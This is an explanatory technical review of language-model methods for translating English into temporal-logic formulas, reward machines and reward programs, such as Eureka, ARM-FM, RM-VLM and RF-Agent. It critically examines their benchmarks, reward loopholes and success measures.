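*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing systems translated the logical part of a sentence with high accuracy. They had more trouble connecting the formula to a particular environment, for example working out which simulator event corresponds to "the package is ready".

Bayat and colleagues considered such tests too easy, because English and Walker's benchmark reuses 43 formula patterns. They generated 1,475 formulas, some of them very complex, and used fixed rules and language models to describe each in English. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 returned an equivalent formula 67.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 62.8% of the time. Adding examples raised these figures by only one to four percentage points. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and their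 time operators became more deeply nested, but the length of the English sentence mattered much less. When they rewrote the requirements as instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 48.4% right.

Those numbers probably understate how well the models would handle ordinary instructions. Software generated the formulas at random, and people rarely give a robot instructions with nine nested conditions about time. Some of the English paraphrases were also faulty. The researchers reviewed the sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten points.

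Results are more encouraging for engineering requirements written in ordinary prose. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models given a few examples in the prompt did well on most of the benchmark, particularly when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span. They failed persistently on a few requirements, including one where they often reversed an "if … then". This error is easy to overlook. For example, G(door_open → has_key) means that the robot has the key whenever the door is open, while G(has_key → door_open) means that the door is open whenever the robot has the key.

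A formula can also have valid syntax but the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a specialised system, produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time but the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. On the same test, the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the meaning right about 15% of the time when given examples. Checking that a formula parses is therefore almost useless for telling whether it matches the instruction.

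Bayat and colleagues' system deals with this by translating the formula back into English with fixed rules and asking the user to confirm it. This step matters because the rest of their process was reliable. Their software found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated robot instructions it supported, and every controller it found satisfied its formula.

### ARM-FM: having language models write the machine

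A language model can also turn English into an automaton without writing a formula first. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reward machines and the labelling functions that drive them.

One of the tasks, DoorKey, comes from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. One model, the generator, receives a description of the objects and the mission. It is prompted to write a reward machine in a fixed format, with as few stages as possible and with events that are true-or-false facts about the state instead of actions. A second model, the critic, reviews the machine using a checklist that covers missing events, unreachable stages, setbacks that carry no penalty, and reward sizes the agent could exploit. The critic either approves the machine or lists changes for the generator to make.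 A person can take the critic's place in any round.

For DoorKey, three rounds gave a machine that pays 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the open door and 1.0 for the green square, and charges 0.2 for losing the key before the door is open. Another prompt then asks for one short Python function per event, and a critic reviews those too. The function for the key is

```python
def has_key(env):
    return env.carrying is not None and env.carrying.type == "key"
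```

GPT-4o also writes an instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". A language model turns the instruction into an embedding (a list of numbers), which the policy receives together with the state. Similar instructions have similar embeddings, so an agent that has learned to pick up a blue key can learn to pick up a red one faster. After each action, the labelling functions check the new state for events, and the machine moves to another stage if an event triggers a transition. The agent receives the machine's reward in addition to the environment's.

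On three long MiniGrid tasks, an agent trained this way reached nearly perfect reward. A standard learner, a learner with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly made no progress. In Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. With the reward machine, it consistently completed the sequence, while the same learner rewarded only for the diamond made little progress. On most of the five Meta-World robot-arm tasks, the machine led to higher success rates than a sparse reward.

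Creus Castanyer and colleagues averaged these results over three random seeds, which is few for reinforcement learning, although a gap between solving a task and learning nothing is unlikely to be luck. The choice of comparisons is a bigger weakness. The labelling functions read the simulator's internal state and the machine rewards intermediate progress, so one would expect it to beat a sparse reward. The researchers did not train an agent on a free-form dense reward program written from the same information, so their results show that these machines work, but not that they work better than ordinary reward code.

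The method also needed more human help than the word "automated" implies. In one MiniGrid task, the first reward machine did not account for the possibility that the agent might drop the key. In another, the rewards were too sparse until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On all the Meta-World tasks, the agent learned to grasp the object without moving it to the goal, and a person had to rescale the rewards.

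To test machine generation on a larger scale, the researchers gave open models of various sizes 1,000 tasks from another grid world, XLand-MiniGrid. Larger models produced correct machines and labelling code more often, and Mistral-Small was better at generating machines than code. A language model, Qwen3-30B, graded the outputs, and nobody checked them by hand. Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest generators, is from the same family as the grader. A grader can miss the errors that a related model tends to make, so the trend with size is more believable than the absolute scores. Running each machine on recorded episodes with known outcomes would have been more convincing.

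The embeddings seem to matter. When one policy had to learn up to ten tasks at once, an agent with both the machine's rewards and the stage descriptions kept performing well, while agents with only one did worse. In a demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that recombined familiar steps, without further training.

### RM-VLM: taking the labels from images

ARM-FM's labelling functions need a simulator that reports what the agent is carrying and which doors are open, but a robot in a real kitchen has only its cameras. Parac and Ardon therefore used a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, to do the labelling. They used the same model, Gemma-4-31B, to write the reward machines.

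The model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and proposes one shared set of events. Then it writes a machine for each part of a task, and software combines the machines. Over 12 tasks with ten attempts each, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to the ones experts had written, and the other six were malformed. When the researchers supplied the events, all 120 were equivalent. When the model was instead asked to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed every time on three of the four robot-arm tasks, where the agent can complete the steps in more than one order.

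To label an image, the model answers one question at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?" It never has to judge how far the whole task has progressed, because the machine keeps track of that. In a simple grid world its labels were 99.6% accurate. For the robot arm, accuracy varied widely:

| Event | Share of images where it holds | Accuracy of the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cube inside the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
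| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

The last figure is worse than it looks. The window is fully open in only 36.1% of the images, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 63.9% of the time.

Because labels can be wrong, RM-VLM keeps a probability for each stage and updates these probabilities with every image, using the model's known error rates and background knowledge about which events can occur together. In an example from Parac and Ardon, the agent must reach a red object, and every object is either a circle or a triangle. Every red object therefore has a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake, and the system puts a 94% probability on the agent not having arrived. If the model reports "red" and "circle", the probability that the agent has arrived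 rises to 84%.

The reward at each step is the change in the estimated total reward the agent has earned so far. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the red object, the dubious label yields about 0.06, whereas a machine that treated every label as correct would give 1.

Parac and Ardon trained policies on recorded episodes and averaged the results over five seeds. Success rates were 95% to 100% on the four grid-world tasks, 53% to 98% on the four robot-arm tasks, and 56% to 93% on four tasks in a first-person 3D room. On every task, RM-VLM beat the alternatives, including systems that use a vision-language model to judge success or progress on the whole instruction. It put a cube in the drawer 87% of the time, compared with 6% for the best alternative.

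These success rates come from policies trained with expert-written machines, events and background knowledge, so they measure the labelling and the handling of uncertainty, not the whole process of turning English into a trained policy. The high score for generating machines suggests that the whole process would often work on these tasks. The system also needs some correctly labelled images to estimate the model's error rates.

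### Why small labelling errors matter

Suppose a labelling function falsely detects an event in 2% of the steps where it has not happened. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false event in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

If a reward depends only on the current state, a wrong reading distorts it for one step. In a reward machine, the error also affects later steps because it changes the machine's state. In the key-and-door machine, a false "door_open" in stage u₁ gives the robot a reward of 0.3 and moves the machine to u₂, from which it cannot return. The robot can then collect the remaining 0.5 by walking home with the door still locked. A false "has_key" does less damage if the machine has a transition for losing the key, because the next correct label sends it back to u₀ and takes back the 0.2 reward.

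Parac and Ardon measured the effect by flipping correct labels at random in the grid world. They compared a version that trusts every label with the version that keeps probabilities, on a task with rules about the order of six objects:

| Chance of flipping each label | Success, trusting labels | Success, keeping probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 79% |
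| 5% | 16% | 52% |

At a flip rate of 2%, the trusting version ended up in a wrong stage in 46% of episodes. This is lower than 87%, presumably in part because a false event does no harm unless it triggers a transition from the current stage. Keeping probabilities helps but doesn't restore the lost performance, and it depends on a reasonable estimate of the error rate. When the true error rate was 5% and the assumed rate was 10%, success fell to zero.

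A simpler defence is to count an event only if the label holds for two steps in a row. If errors are independent and occur in 2% of steps, this reduces the chance of a false event in 100 steps from 87% to about 4%, but it delays detection by one step. Real errors are often not independent, though, because consecutive camera images are almost the same and a model that mislabels one is likely to mislabel the next.

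When the task was to close the window and drawer and lock them again, RM-VLM succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with correct ones. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same imperfect labels but did worse on the two tasks that involve the cube.

### What can be verified

Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe reward machines as more verifiable than a reward function written as a single block. This is true of their structure, because a machine has only a handful of stages and transitions. A person or a short program can check all of them for unreachable stages, missing transitions for setbacks, and loops that an agent could repeat for reward.

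Their own appendix shows why such a check is useful. They sketch a proof that the machine leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged if the final reward is large enough and the rewards around any loop of stages sum to zero or less. They report that all their machines meet the loop condition, but the printed machine for Meta-World does not. It gives a reward of 0.20 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.40 for a grasp. Losing the grasp gives −0.40 and returns the machine to its first stage. An arm that approaches, grasps and lets go gains 0.20 each time, and it is still near the object, so it can repeat the loop.

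The printed Craftium machine has a different fault. It assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that don't exist, so as printed it rewards only collecting wood. The trained agent did collect everything, so the experiments probably used different code. In both cases, a reader can find the fault in a few minutes without training anything, which would be much harder in a long reward program with many interacting terms.

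Inspecting a reward machine can't show whether its events mean what their names suggest. In one of the MiniGrid tasks, the machine gives a reward of 0.3 for the event "entered_goal_room". The labelling function for this event returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, and a comment in the code marks this as an example check. If the goal room is somewhere else, the machine will reward the agent for entering the wrong part of the map, and every check of the machine's stages and loops will still pass. A designer can read this one-line function and test it on saved states. If a vision-language model does the labelling instead, the designer can only measure how often the labels are wrong, separately for each event.

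The same problem arises with the cubes. If the "red_on_green" event in a reward machine for stacking checks only the distance to the target, a falling cube can trigger it, even if the machine's stages are correct. The labelling function therefore needs the counter from the first program.

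## Improving a program by training on it and rewriting it

The first program for the cubes looks sensible line by line, but reading it doesn't show how a policy trained on it will behave. A designer has to train a policy and score it to find out, then revise the program. Ma and colleagues automated this loop in 2023 with Eureka, and several later methods each change part of its design.

### How Eureka searches

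Eureka starts by giving GPT-4 the task description and part of the environment's source code. A script cuts the code down to the lines that compute the agent's observations, because these contain the variables that a reward program can use. For the cubes, those lines would define the two cube positions, the gripper's position and whether the gripper holds the red cube. The rest of the prompt is the same for every task. It includes advice to keep reward components within a fixed range, for instance with an exponential, and an instruction not to invent input variables, but no template or sample reward.

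The search then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidates from the same prompt.
2. Eureka trains one policy on each candidate that runs, and scores each policy with the success measure.
3. The best candidate of the round goes back to the model, with a record of how each component of its reward moved during training.
4. The model writes 16 revised versions, and the next round begins.

Each search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task because a search that starts with a poor idea may just keep building on it.

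The only history in Eureka's prompt is the latest winner and its record, without the 15 losing candidates or anything from earlier rounds. Each new round starts from the previous round's winner, even if an older program scored higher. Eureka does store the best program it has seen and returns it at the end, so a bad round wastes training but doesn't make the final result worse.

Writing 16 candidates at a time makes it likely that at least one will run. If 80% of programs failed to run, the chance that a whole batch failed would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8%. Ma and colleagues report that the first batch contained at least one working program in every environment. But if the model handled a task so poorly that 99% of its programs failed, the whole batch would fail 85% of the time.

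The same arithmetic applies to programs that are good as well as runnable. If 5% of candidates were good, a batch of 16 would contain at least one good program 56% of the time, and 80 candidates drawn the same way would contain at least one 98% of the time. Some of Eureka's success must therefore come from generating many candidates. To measure how much revision adds, Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with 32 first attempts, and the two rounds did better on both benchmarks. They call revision indispensable on this evidence, although they didn't compare the full five rounds with 80 first attempts.

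### The record of each component

Eureka requires every reward program to return its components separately as well as their total. During training, it logs each component and the success measure at regular intervals, then includes these values in the next prompt, along with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.

For the cube program, a record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

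| | Start | One third | Two thirds | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| hold | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| place | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| success | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The success score alone can't distinguish this arm from one that never touched a cube. The other rows show that the arm has learned to carry the red cube to its place but then keeps holding it, so the fault must lie in how the program rewards letting go.

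The prompt also includes advice on reading the record. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole program. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, and scale down one that is much larger than the rest. The first rule would be bad advice for the cubes, where two thirds of the program already works.

In one published example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. Its reward for speed rose from about 1 to over 200 during training, while its reward for an upright posture stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 divided the speed by five in the exponential used to compute the speed reward, which would reduce a reward of 200 to about 3, and added a penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

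The model's reasoning is less reliable in a second example, where a robot hand turns an object to a series of target orientations. The only component, closeness to the target, was flat at about 0.34 after the first checkpoint, while the number of targets reached in a row climbed to 9.29. A flat component was harmless here because a new target appears whenever the hand reaches the old one. GPT-4 kept it and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

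penalty = exp(−10 · (speed − 5)) if speed is above 5, otherwise 0

This formula does the opposite of what the model's explanation describes. The penalty is 1 just above the threshold but falls to 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so very fast spinning is barely penalized. The score still rose to 10.43, but Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search, so an increase of that size could be luck. The loop selects programs by score and doesn't check whether they match the model's explanations.

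Even so, the record helps. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with the success measure alone, the average score on the nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, fell by 28.6%. The loss was larger for robots with many joints.

### What a search costs

Running five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, produces 400 candidates per task, or up to 11,600 for the 29 tasks that Ma and colleagues tested. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so all five could take almost five days. This is feasible only because Isaac Gym simulates many copies of a robot in parallel, and training 400 policies on a physical arm to choose one reward would not be.

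Training the policies accounts for almost all of the cost. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka and paid about 18 cents for the language model's work on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot runs forward. Their own method cost 32 cents. Training took an average of nine hours per Isaac Gym task on four consumer graphics cards, and 40 hours per task in a harder, two-handed benchmark where they allowed more candidates.

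### Results against expert rewards

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's programs with the benchmarks' own rewards, which were written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat these expert rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 tasks in the two-handed benchmark. They report in the abstract that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks. That is 24 of 29, so the figure seems to count ties as wins.

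The second headline number is an average improvement of 52%. It comes from a normalised score:

(score of the method − score with a sparse reward) / |score with the human reward − score with a sparse reward|

Scores are scaled so that training on the success measure itself (the sparse reward) gives 0 and training on the human-written reward gives 1. Eureka averaged 1.52. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 because the raw scores on a few tasks were enormous. The limit keeps those tasks from dominating the average, but it also means that any task where Eureka did worse than the sparse reward counts as 0, however much worse it did.

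Eureka trained five policies on each final program, scored ten checkpoints of each policy, and averaged the policies' best scores. Every method was scored this way, but taking the best checkpoint favors rewards whose policies peak and then get worse. Eureka's training curves were less smooth than those of the human rewards, so it may have gained slightly from this. However, the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

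A bigger asymmetry is that Eureka could test up to 400 programs against the success measure. The benchmarks' designers probably tried far fewer, and they may also have cared about things the measure leaves out. The result shows that a large automatic search beats the reward an expert happened to publish, but not that GPT-4 was better than an expert at writing a single program.

The search can also start from an expert's program, treating it as the winner of the first round. Ma and colleagues tried this on two-handed tasks, and the result beat both the expert's program and Eureka starting from nothing. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, the search raised the success rate from 11% with the human reward to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers know which variables matter but are less good at combining them, which fits these results.

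Their best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. Training directly on spinning failed, so they split the task into two stages. They first had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it. They then continued training that policy with the same reward, but with targets in a fixed order that traces out a spin. Ma and colleagues report that the resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, while neither the first stage alone nor training from scratch completed a single cycle. People chose the two stages and the sequence of targets, and Eureka wrote the reward that worked for both stages.

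### The search needs a success measure

All of this depends on a success measure that a person has already written as code. On the 20 two-handed tasks, the sparse reward was this measure. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) lists average success rates of 10.4% for the sparse reward, 45.9% for the human rewards and 55.3% for Eureka. The goal was equally formal in all three cases, and Eureka added a reward that made it easier for the learner to reach.

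Any gap in the measure carries over to the result. Several of the benchmark's measures check less than the task description asks for:

| Task description | What the measure checks | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Whether any water comes out |
| Stack two blocks as a tower | Both blocks are close to their goal positions | Whether the hands have let go |
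| Hold and swing a cup with two hands | The cup is within 45 degrees of its target angle | Whether both hands hold the cup |
| Run as fast as possible | Progress at each step | How the robot moves |

The 91% success rate with the kettle therefore measures how often the spout ended up near the bucket. Those policies may well pour water too, but the rate doesn't measure pouring. Like a cube measure that omits "let go", the block measure doesn't check whether the block was released.

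A larger search makes such gaps more dangerous. If one candidate program in 200 leads to a policy that satisfies the measure without doing the task, a search over 400 candidates will probably find one, while a designer who tries three by hand probably won't. If that policy gets the highest score, the search will return its program.

The door tasks show that the success measure determines which program wins, even when it contradicts the English description. The description of DoorOpenInward says to close an open door, but the measure counts a success when the handle distance is above 0.5, which presumably means that the door is open. Two tasks about closing a door have the reverse mistake. GPT-4 received these descriptions as its goals. A program that followed them faithfully would have scored close to zero and lost to any candidate that misread the description in a way that matched the measure.

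The designer could also ask the language model to write the measure, as Cardenoso and Caarls did. The designer then doesn't have to write it by hand, but the search has no check that is independent of how the model interpreted the goal. For goals that no formula captures well, such as running naturally, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with comments from a person who watched the robot.

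### Why the best rewards look unlike human ones

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka's rewards with the human ones on the Isaac Gym tasks by computing both at every step of a training run and calculating their correlation. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated weakly with the human reward but produced better policies. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative.

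They take this as a sign that the search discovered design principles that run against human intuition. Human-written rewards are probably further from the best possible on hard tasks, which leaves more room for rewards that are different and better.

The less favourable interpretation is that the search optimised the success measure and ignored whatever else the experts had put into their rewards. Expert rewards often include terms for qualities such as smooth movement, which a measure of speed or final position doesn't capture. A program without those terms would correlate less with the expert's reward but could still score higher on the success measure.

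The two negatively correlated programs that Ma and colleagues print give some support to each view. One is for a robot arm that opens a cabinet drawer. It adds two terms for reaching the handle, worth at most 1 each, to exp(20 × opening). An attempt counts as a success once the opening passes 0.39, where the exponential is worth about 2,400, so nearly all of the reward comes from the same quantity that determines success. The idea is sensible but hardly counterintuitive, and it scored 11.98 on a scale where the human reward scores 1.

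The other program, for turning an object in a robot hand, seems to contain a mistake. It compares two orientations by a number that is 1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they are as different as possible. It then converts −1, 0 and 1 into rotation rewards of about 1.65, 1 and 1, so an object turned completely the wrong way can earn as much for rotation as one that matches its target exactly. The policy still scored 1.45, perhaps because over half of the range the reward does rise as the object gets closer to its target. A negative correlation here is better evidence of a bug that the learner overcame than of a new principle.

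Correlation at single steps is also a weak test of whether two rewards encourage the same behavior, since rewards that look very different can share the same best policy. To choose between the two interpretations, someone would have to judge the policies on qualities that the success measure ignores, rather than rely on the correlations.

### Using more of the search history

Eureka throws away most of what it learns, because only one program and its record survive each round. Gao and colleagues keep everything in a tree. Each node holds a program, the idea behind it, its score and its training record. To decide where to work next, their system, RF-Agent, starts at the root and moves repeatedly to the child with the highest priority. In simplified notation,

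priority = value + λ · (√(2 ln(M + 1) / N) + s)

Here the value is a score between 0 and 1 for the node and its descendants, M and N are the visit counts of the parent and the node, and s comes from the language model's estimate of how good the program is. The estimate is useful early in the search, when every program may score zero. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero by the end.

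For example, suppose one node has a value of 0.9 after eight visits and its sibling has a value of 0.5 after one. Ignoring s, their priorities at the start are about 1.20 and 1.36, so the search tries the weaker but less explored program. After 70 of 80 candidates, λ is 0.05. With the same values and visit counts, the priorities are then about 0.94 and 0.61, so the search chooses the stronger program.

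At the chosen node, the model writes eight new programs in five ways. It changes the components, changes only the numbers, borrows from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree, reasons about the revisions that led to the node, or tries something unlike the existing programs. When Gao and colleagues allowed only the first two ways, the score fell by 18% on Ant and 16% on a task with a robot hand, so drawing on the wider history seems to help.

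*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores components, called modules, instead of whole programs. Each module has a name, a description and its own code, and stays in a shared pool from round to round. A reward program is a weighted sum of modules from the pool. In each round the model proposes modules to add, delete, modify or rewrite, and the system does a training run for each of three versions of the pool. If every version scores well below the best result so far, the system goes back to the previous pool. Otherwise it merges the successful versions and keeps the best copy of each module.

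For the cubes, a pool would keep a good "reach" module while the model tried different ways to reward letting go. With whole programs, the model has to copy the good part every time and may change it by accident. But as with any plain sum, conditions about the stage of the task have to go inside the modules.

Liu and colleagues present stability as a main advantage of their method. They plot two tasks on which the scores of Eureka and RF-Agent fluctuated between rounds while MLREF's stayed steady. On both tasks, however, Eureka's final program did better than MLREF's. Eureka returns the best program it has seen, so fluctuations between rounds matter less than they appear to in the plots.

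### Tuning the structure and the numbers separately

Writing a reward program involves choosing its components and setting the weights and thresholds inside them. Language models are good at suggesting components, but they have no special ability to guess that a weight should be 0.3 rather than 0.5. Ordinary numerical search can find these values.

Liu and colleagues set each weight by combining the model's assessment with the correlation between the module's value and the success measure during training. Without this step, scores on three test tasks averaged 64% of the full method's. However, correlation is a rough guide to what a component contributes. In the earlier robot hand example, the component for closeness to the target was the entire reward, yet it stayed flat for most of training while the success count rose. R\*, a method from 2025, also handles a program's structure and parameters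 separately. According to Liu and colleagues, it recombines parts of programs by their syntax and uses preferences to tune the parameters.

Mo's method first looks for components that the model is unsure about. The model writes several versions of each component, and software compares them as text and by meaning. The uncertainty of a component is

U = 1 − max(textual similarity, similarity in meaning)

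For example, similarities of 0.6 and 0.85 give a U of 0.15. The model rewrites components with a high U. A numerical method called Bayesian optimisation then tunes the numbers in each component separately. Mo reports that the uncertainty step reduced the training needed to reach a given performance by 20%, and that Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster than asking the language model for better numbers.

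This kind of uncertainty measures how consistent the model's outputs are. If every version of a component contains the same error, U is low and the error stays. Tuning components separately also requires someone to write an objective for each one, such as speed or stability, and each objective can have gaps. Components can also interfere with one another. For example, the best setting for speed alone may make a robot fall over.

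### Spending less training on weak candidates

Eureka trains every working candidate to the end, including those that are obviously failing. ORSO, a method from 2024, instead selects among reward programs while policies are still training. Suppose 16 candidates each get a quarter of the normal training, and only the best four continue to the end. The total training is then equivalent to 16 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.75 = 7 full runs instead of 16.

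Judging programs by early results risks favouring rewards that produce quick progress over those that lead to the best final policy. In the cube task, a program that gives a large reward for grasping may look best after a quarter of the training and still never produce a stack. Experiments by Liu and colleagues, who trained for 3,000 epochs during the search and 20,000 in the final test, hint at how common this is. With the full method, the program that looked best in the short runs was also best in the long ones on the three tasks they checked, but when parts of the method were removed, the program chosen from the short runs often did worse than expected in the final test. A designer can reduce the risk by starting all candidates from the same partly trained policy, so that they are compared on the stage of the task that matters.

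### How large the gains over Eureka are

Three of these methods have numerical comparisons with Eureka. The Isaac Gym scores below are normalised as before, except that there is no upper limit of 3 in the comparisons by Gao and Liu. The scores for the two-handed tasks are success rates.

| Method | Tasks | Training runs per task | Language model | Score of the method | Score of Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
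| RF-Agent | 7 from Isaac Gym | 80 | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 2.00 |
| RF-Agent | 7 from Isaac Gym | 80 | GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| MLREF | 7 from Isaac Gym | about 80 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| MLREF | 10 two-handed | about 80 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | 9 from Isaac Gym | not stated | not stated | 5.62 | 2.66 |
| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | 20 two-handed | not stated | not stated | 65.6% | 55.3% |

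Only the first four rows compare methods under similar conditions. Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both reran Eureka with the same language model and about the same number of training runs as their own method. Mo doesn't name the model or give the number of candidates, so the gain in the last two rows could come from a newer model or more candidates.

Even the fair comparisons on Isaac Gym depend heavily on one task. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the arm opened the cabinet 11% of the time with the human reward and 4% with the sparse one. The normalised score divides by this difference of 0.07, so every seven percentage points of extra success on the cabinet adds a full point to the task's score. The averages for the other six tasks, calculated from the published results, look quite different:

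| Comparison | New method | Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent with GPT-4o | 1.34 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| MLREF with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.56 | 1.64 |

RF-Agent's advantage with GPT-4o shrinks from 34% to 12%, and MLREF's disappears. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RF-Agent also scored 1.49 on these six tasks, below Eureka. MLREF's advantage in opening the cabinet is real, with a success rate of 99.7% compared with Eureka's 39.7%, but the result covers only one cabinet.

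On the two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average but was best on only two of the ten, while Eureka was best on five. The 4.4-percentage-point difference in average has a standard error of about 4 points, counting only variation between training runs. Repeating the whole search would add more variation, and neither comparison measures that for Eureka.

The evidence for RF-Agent is stronger when the language model is weak. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat Eureka by half on the six tasks left after excluding the cabinet task. On ten two-handed tasks with 512 candidates each, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human rewards on the tasks that experts had found easier. Eureka reached less than half the success rate of the human rewards on three of those tasks, including block stacking.

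Gao and colleagues also tried two unusual tasks for Ant, lying on its back and running to a checkpoint and back, to check that the models weren't just recalling published rewards. Eureka's programs succeeded 64% of the time on the first task and 52% on the second, and RF-Agent's succeeded 73% and 82% of the time, compared with 12% and 5% for the sparse reward. Both methods therefore work on goals that probably have no published reward code.

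The choice of language model may matter more than the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o in their own method, the average score on three tasks fell to 41% of the original, a bigger drop than removing the module pool, the reflection or the weight tuning caused. Success at opening a bottle fell from 99% to 4%. With a current model, a designer who has a fast simulator and a trustworthy success measure can reasonably start with Eureka's simple loop and add a tree or a pool only if the scores stop improving.

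Block stacking remains hard for all three methods in Liu and colleagues' tests. Eureka succeeded 12% of the time, RF-Agent 14% and MLREF 31%, with large differences between training runs. The task uses two many-jointed hands, which makes it much harder than moving cubes with a simple gripper. The success rates are still low, given that the measure doesn't require the hands to let go.

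## Revising a program from human feedback

An automatic search such as Eureka's can only fix faults that affect its success measure. If the measure for the cubes leaves out "let go", a policy that holds the red cube in place forever gets a perfect score, although anyone who watches a single rollout can see what is wrong. For other goals, such as running with a natural gait, there may be no usable measure. In both cases a person can judge the policy's behaviour instead.

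The designer trains a policy on the current reward program and records some rollouts. A person watches them and gives feedback, which the language model uses to rewrite the program. The designer then trains a new policy and repeats the process. The feedback can be a written comment, a choice between rollouts, a demonstration of the task or a direct change to the code.

### Written comments

After a few minutes of watching, a person can write a one-sentence comment that tells the model what went wrong and what to do instead. Xie and colleagues designed Text2Reward to ask for a comment after every training run, and they describe two uses for it. One is to add a missing requirement, such as "Use the door handles" for an instruction to open a cabinet. The other is to give the learner intermediate steps toward the same goal, such as replacing "clean up the desk" with an instruction to pick up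 the items and put them in a drawer.

They tried the first use on Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, with the instruction to lie down. The instruction doesn't specify which way up the robot should be, and under the first policy it lay the way the user didn't want. The user wrote that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", GPT-4 rewrote the program, and under the next policy the robot lay down correctly. A success measure based on the instruction alone could not have distinguished the two positions, because both count as lying down.

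Cube stacking needed a different kind of correction. The first program gave a reward of 5 for each step in which the cube rested on the other one with the gripper open. Otherwise it gave up to 1 each for being near the cube, holding it and having it in the right place. The trained arm stacked the cube and never let go. The comment was "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B", and GPT-4 changed the rewards as follows:

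| Situation at one step | First program | After the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Cube at rest in its place, gripper holding it | about 3 | about 5 |
| Cube at rest in its place, gripper open | 5 | 10 |

The advantage of letting go rose from 2 to 5 per step, and the arm began to succeed some of the time. In a second comment, the person giving feedback asked for a denser reward so that the arm would complete the task more reliably.

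Xie and colleagues ran two rounds of feedback on programs that GPT-4 had written, some with a worked example in the prompt and some without. The programs written with an example went from no success to almost complete success. The others started out worse and improved less. A likely reason is that a comment usually addresses the most visible fault, while a poor program has several.

The researchers gave all this feedback themselves. Like ordinary users, they looked only at the videos and the learning curve, but they already knew what a reward program needs. Someone with no training in reinforcement learning would be unlikely to ask for a "denser reward". The results therefore show that GPT-4 could act on well-chosen feedback, but not that most users would give such feedback.

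### Teaching a humanoid to run

Ma and colleagues used human comments instead of Eureka's automatic record to teach a simulated humanoid to run. GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round rather than 16.

| Round | Main features of GPT-4's program | The person's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward for forward speed; penalties for energy use, strained joints and falling | The robot moves in squat jumps |
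| 2 | New rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso; new penalty for lifting the feet | It walks like a duck, with a very low torso |
| 3 | Double reward for an upright torso; new reward for height and penalty for a low torso | It hops on one foot |
| 4 | New penalties for uneven use of the legs and fast rotation; both terms for torso height removed | The penalty for a low torso is missing |
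| 5 | Penalty for a low torso restored | |

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the robot trained from comments and one of a robot trained on the best reward from Eureka's automatic search. The students had not worked on the research, and their experience with reinforcement learning varied widely. A large majority preferred the robot trained from comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

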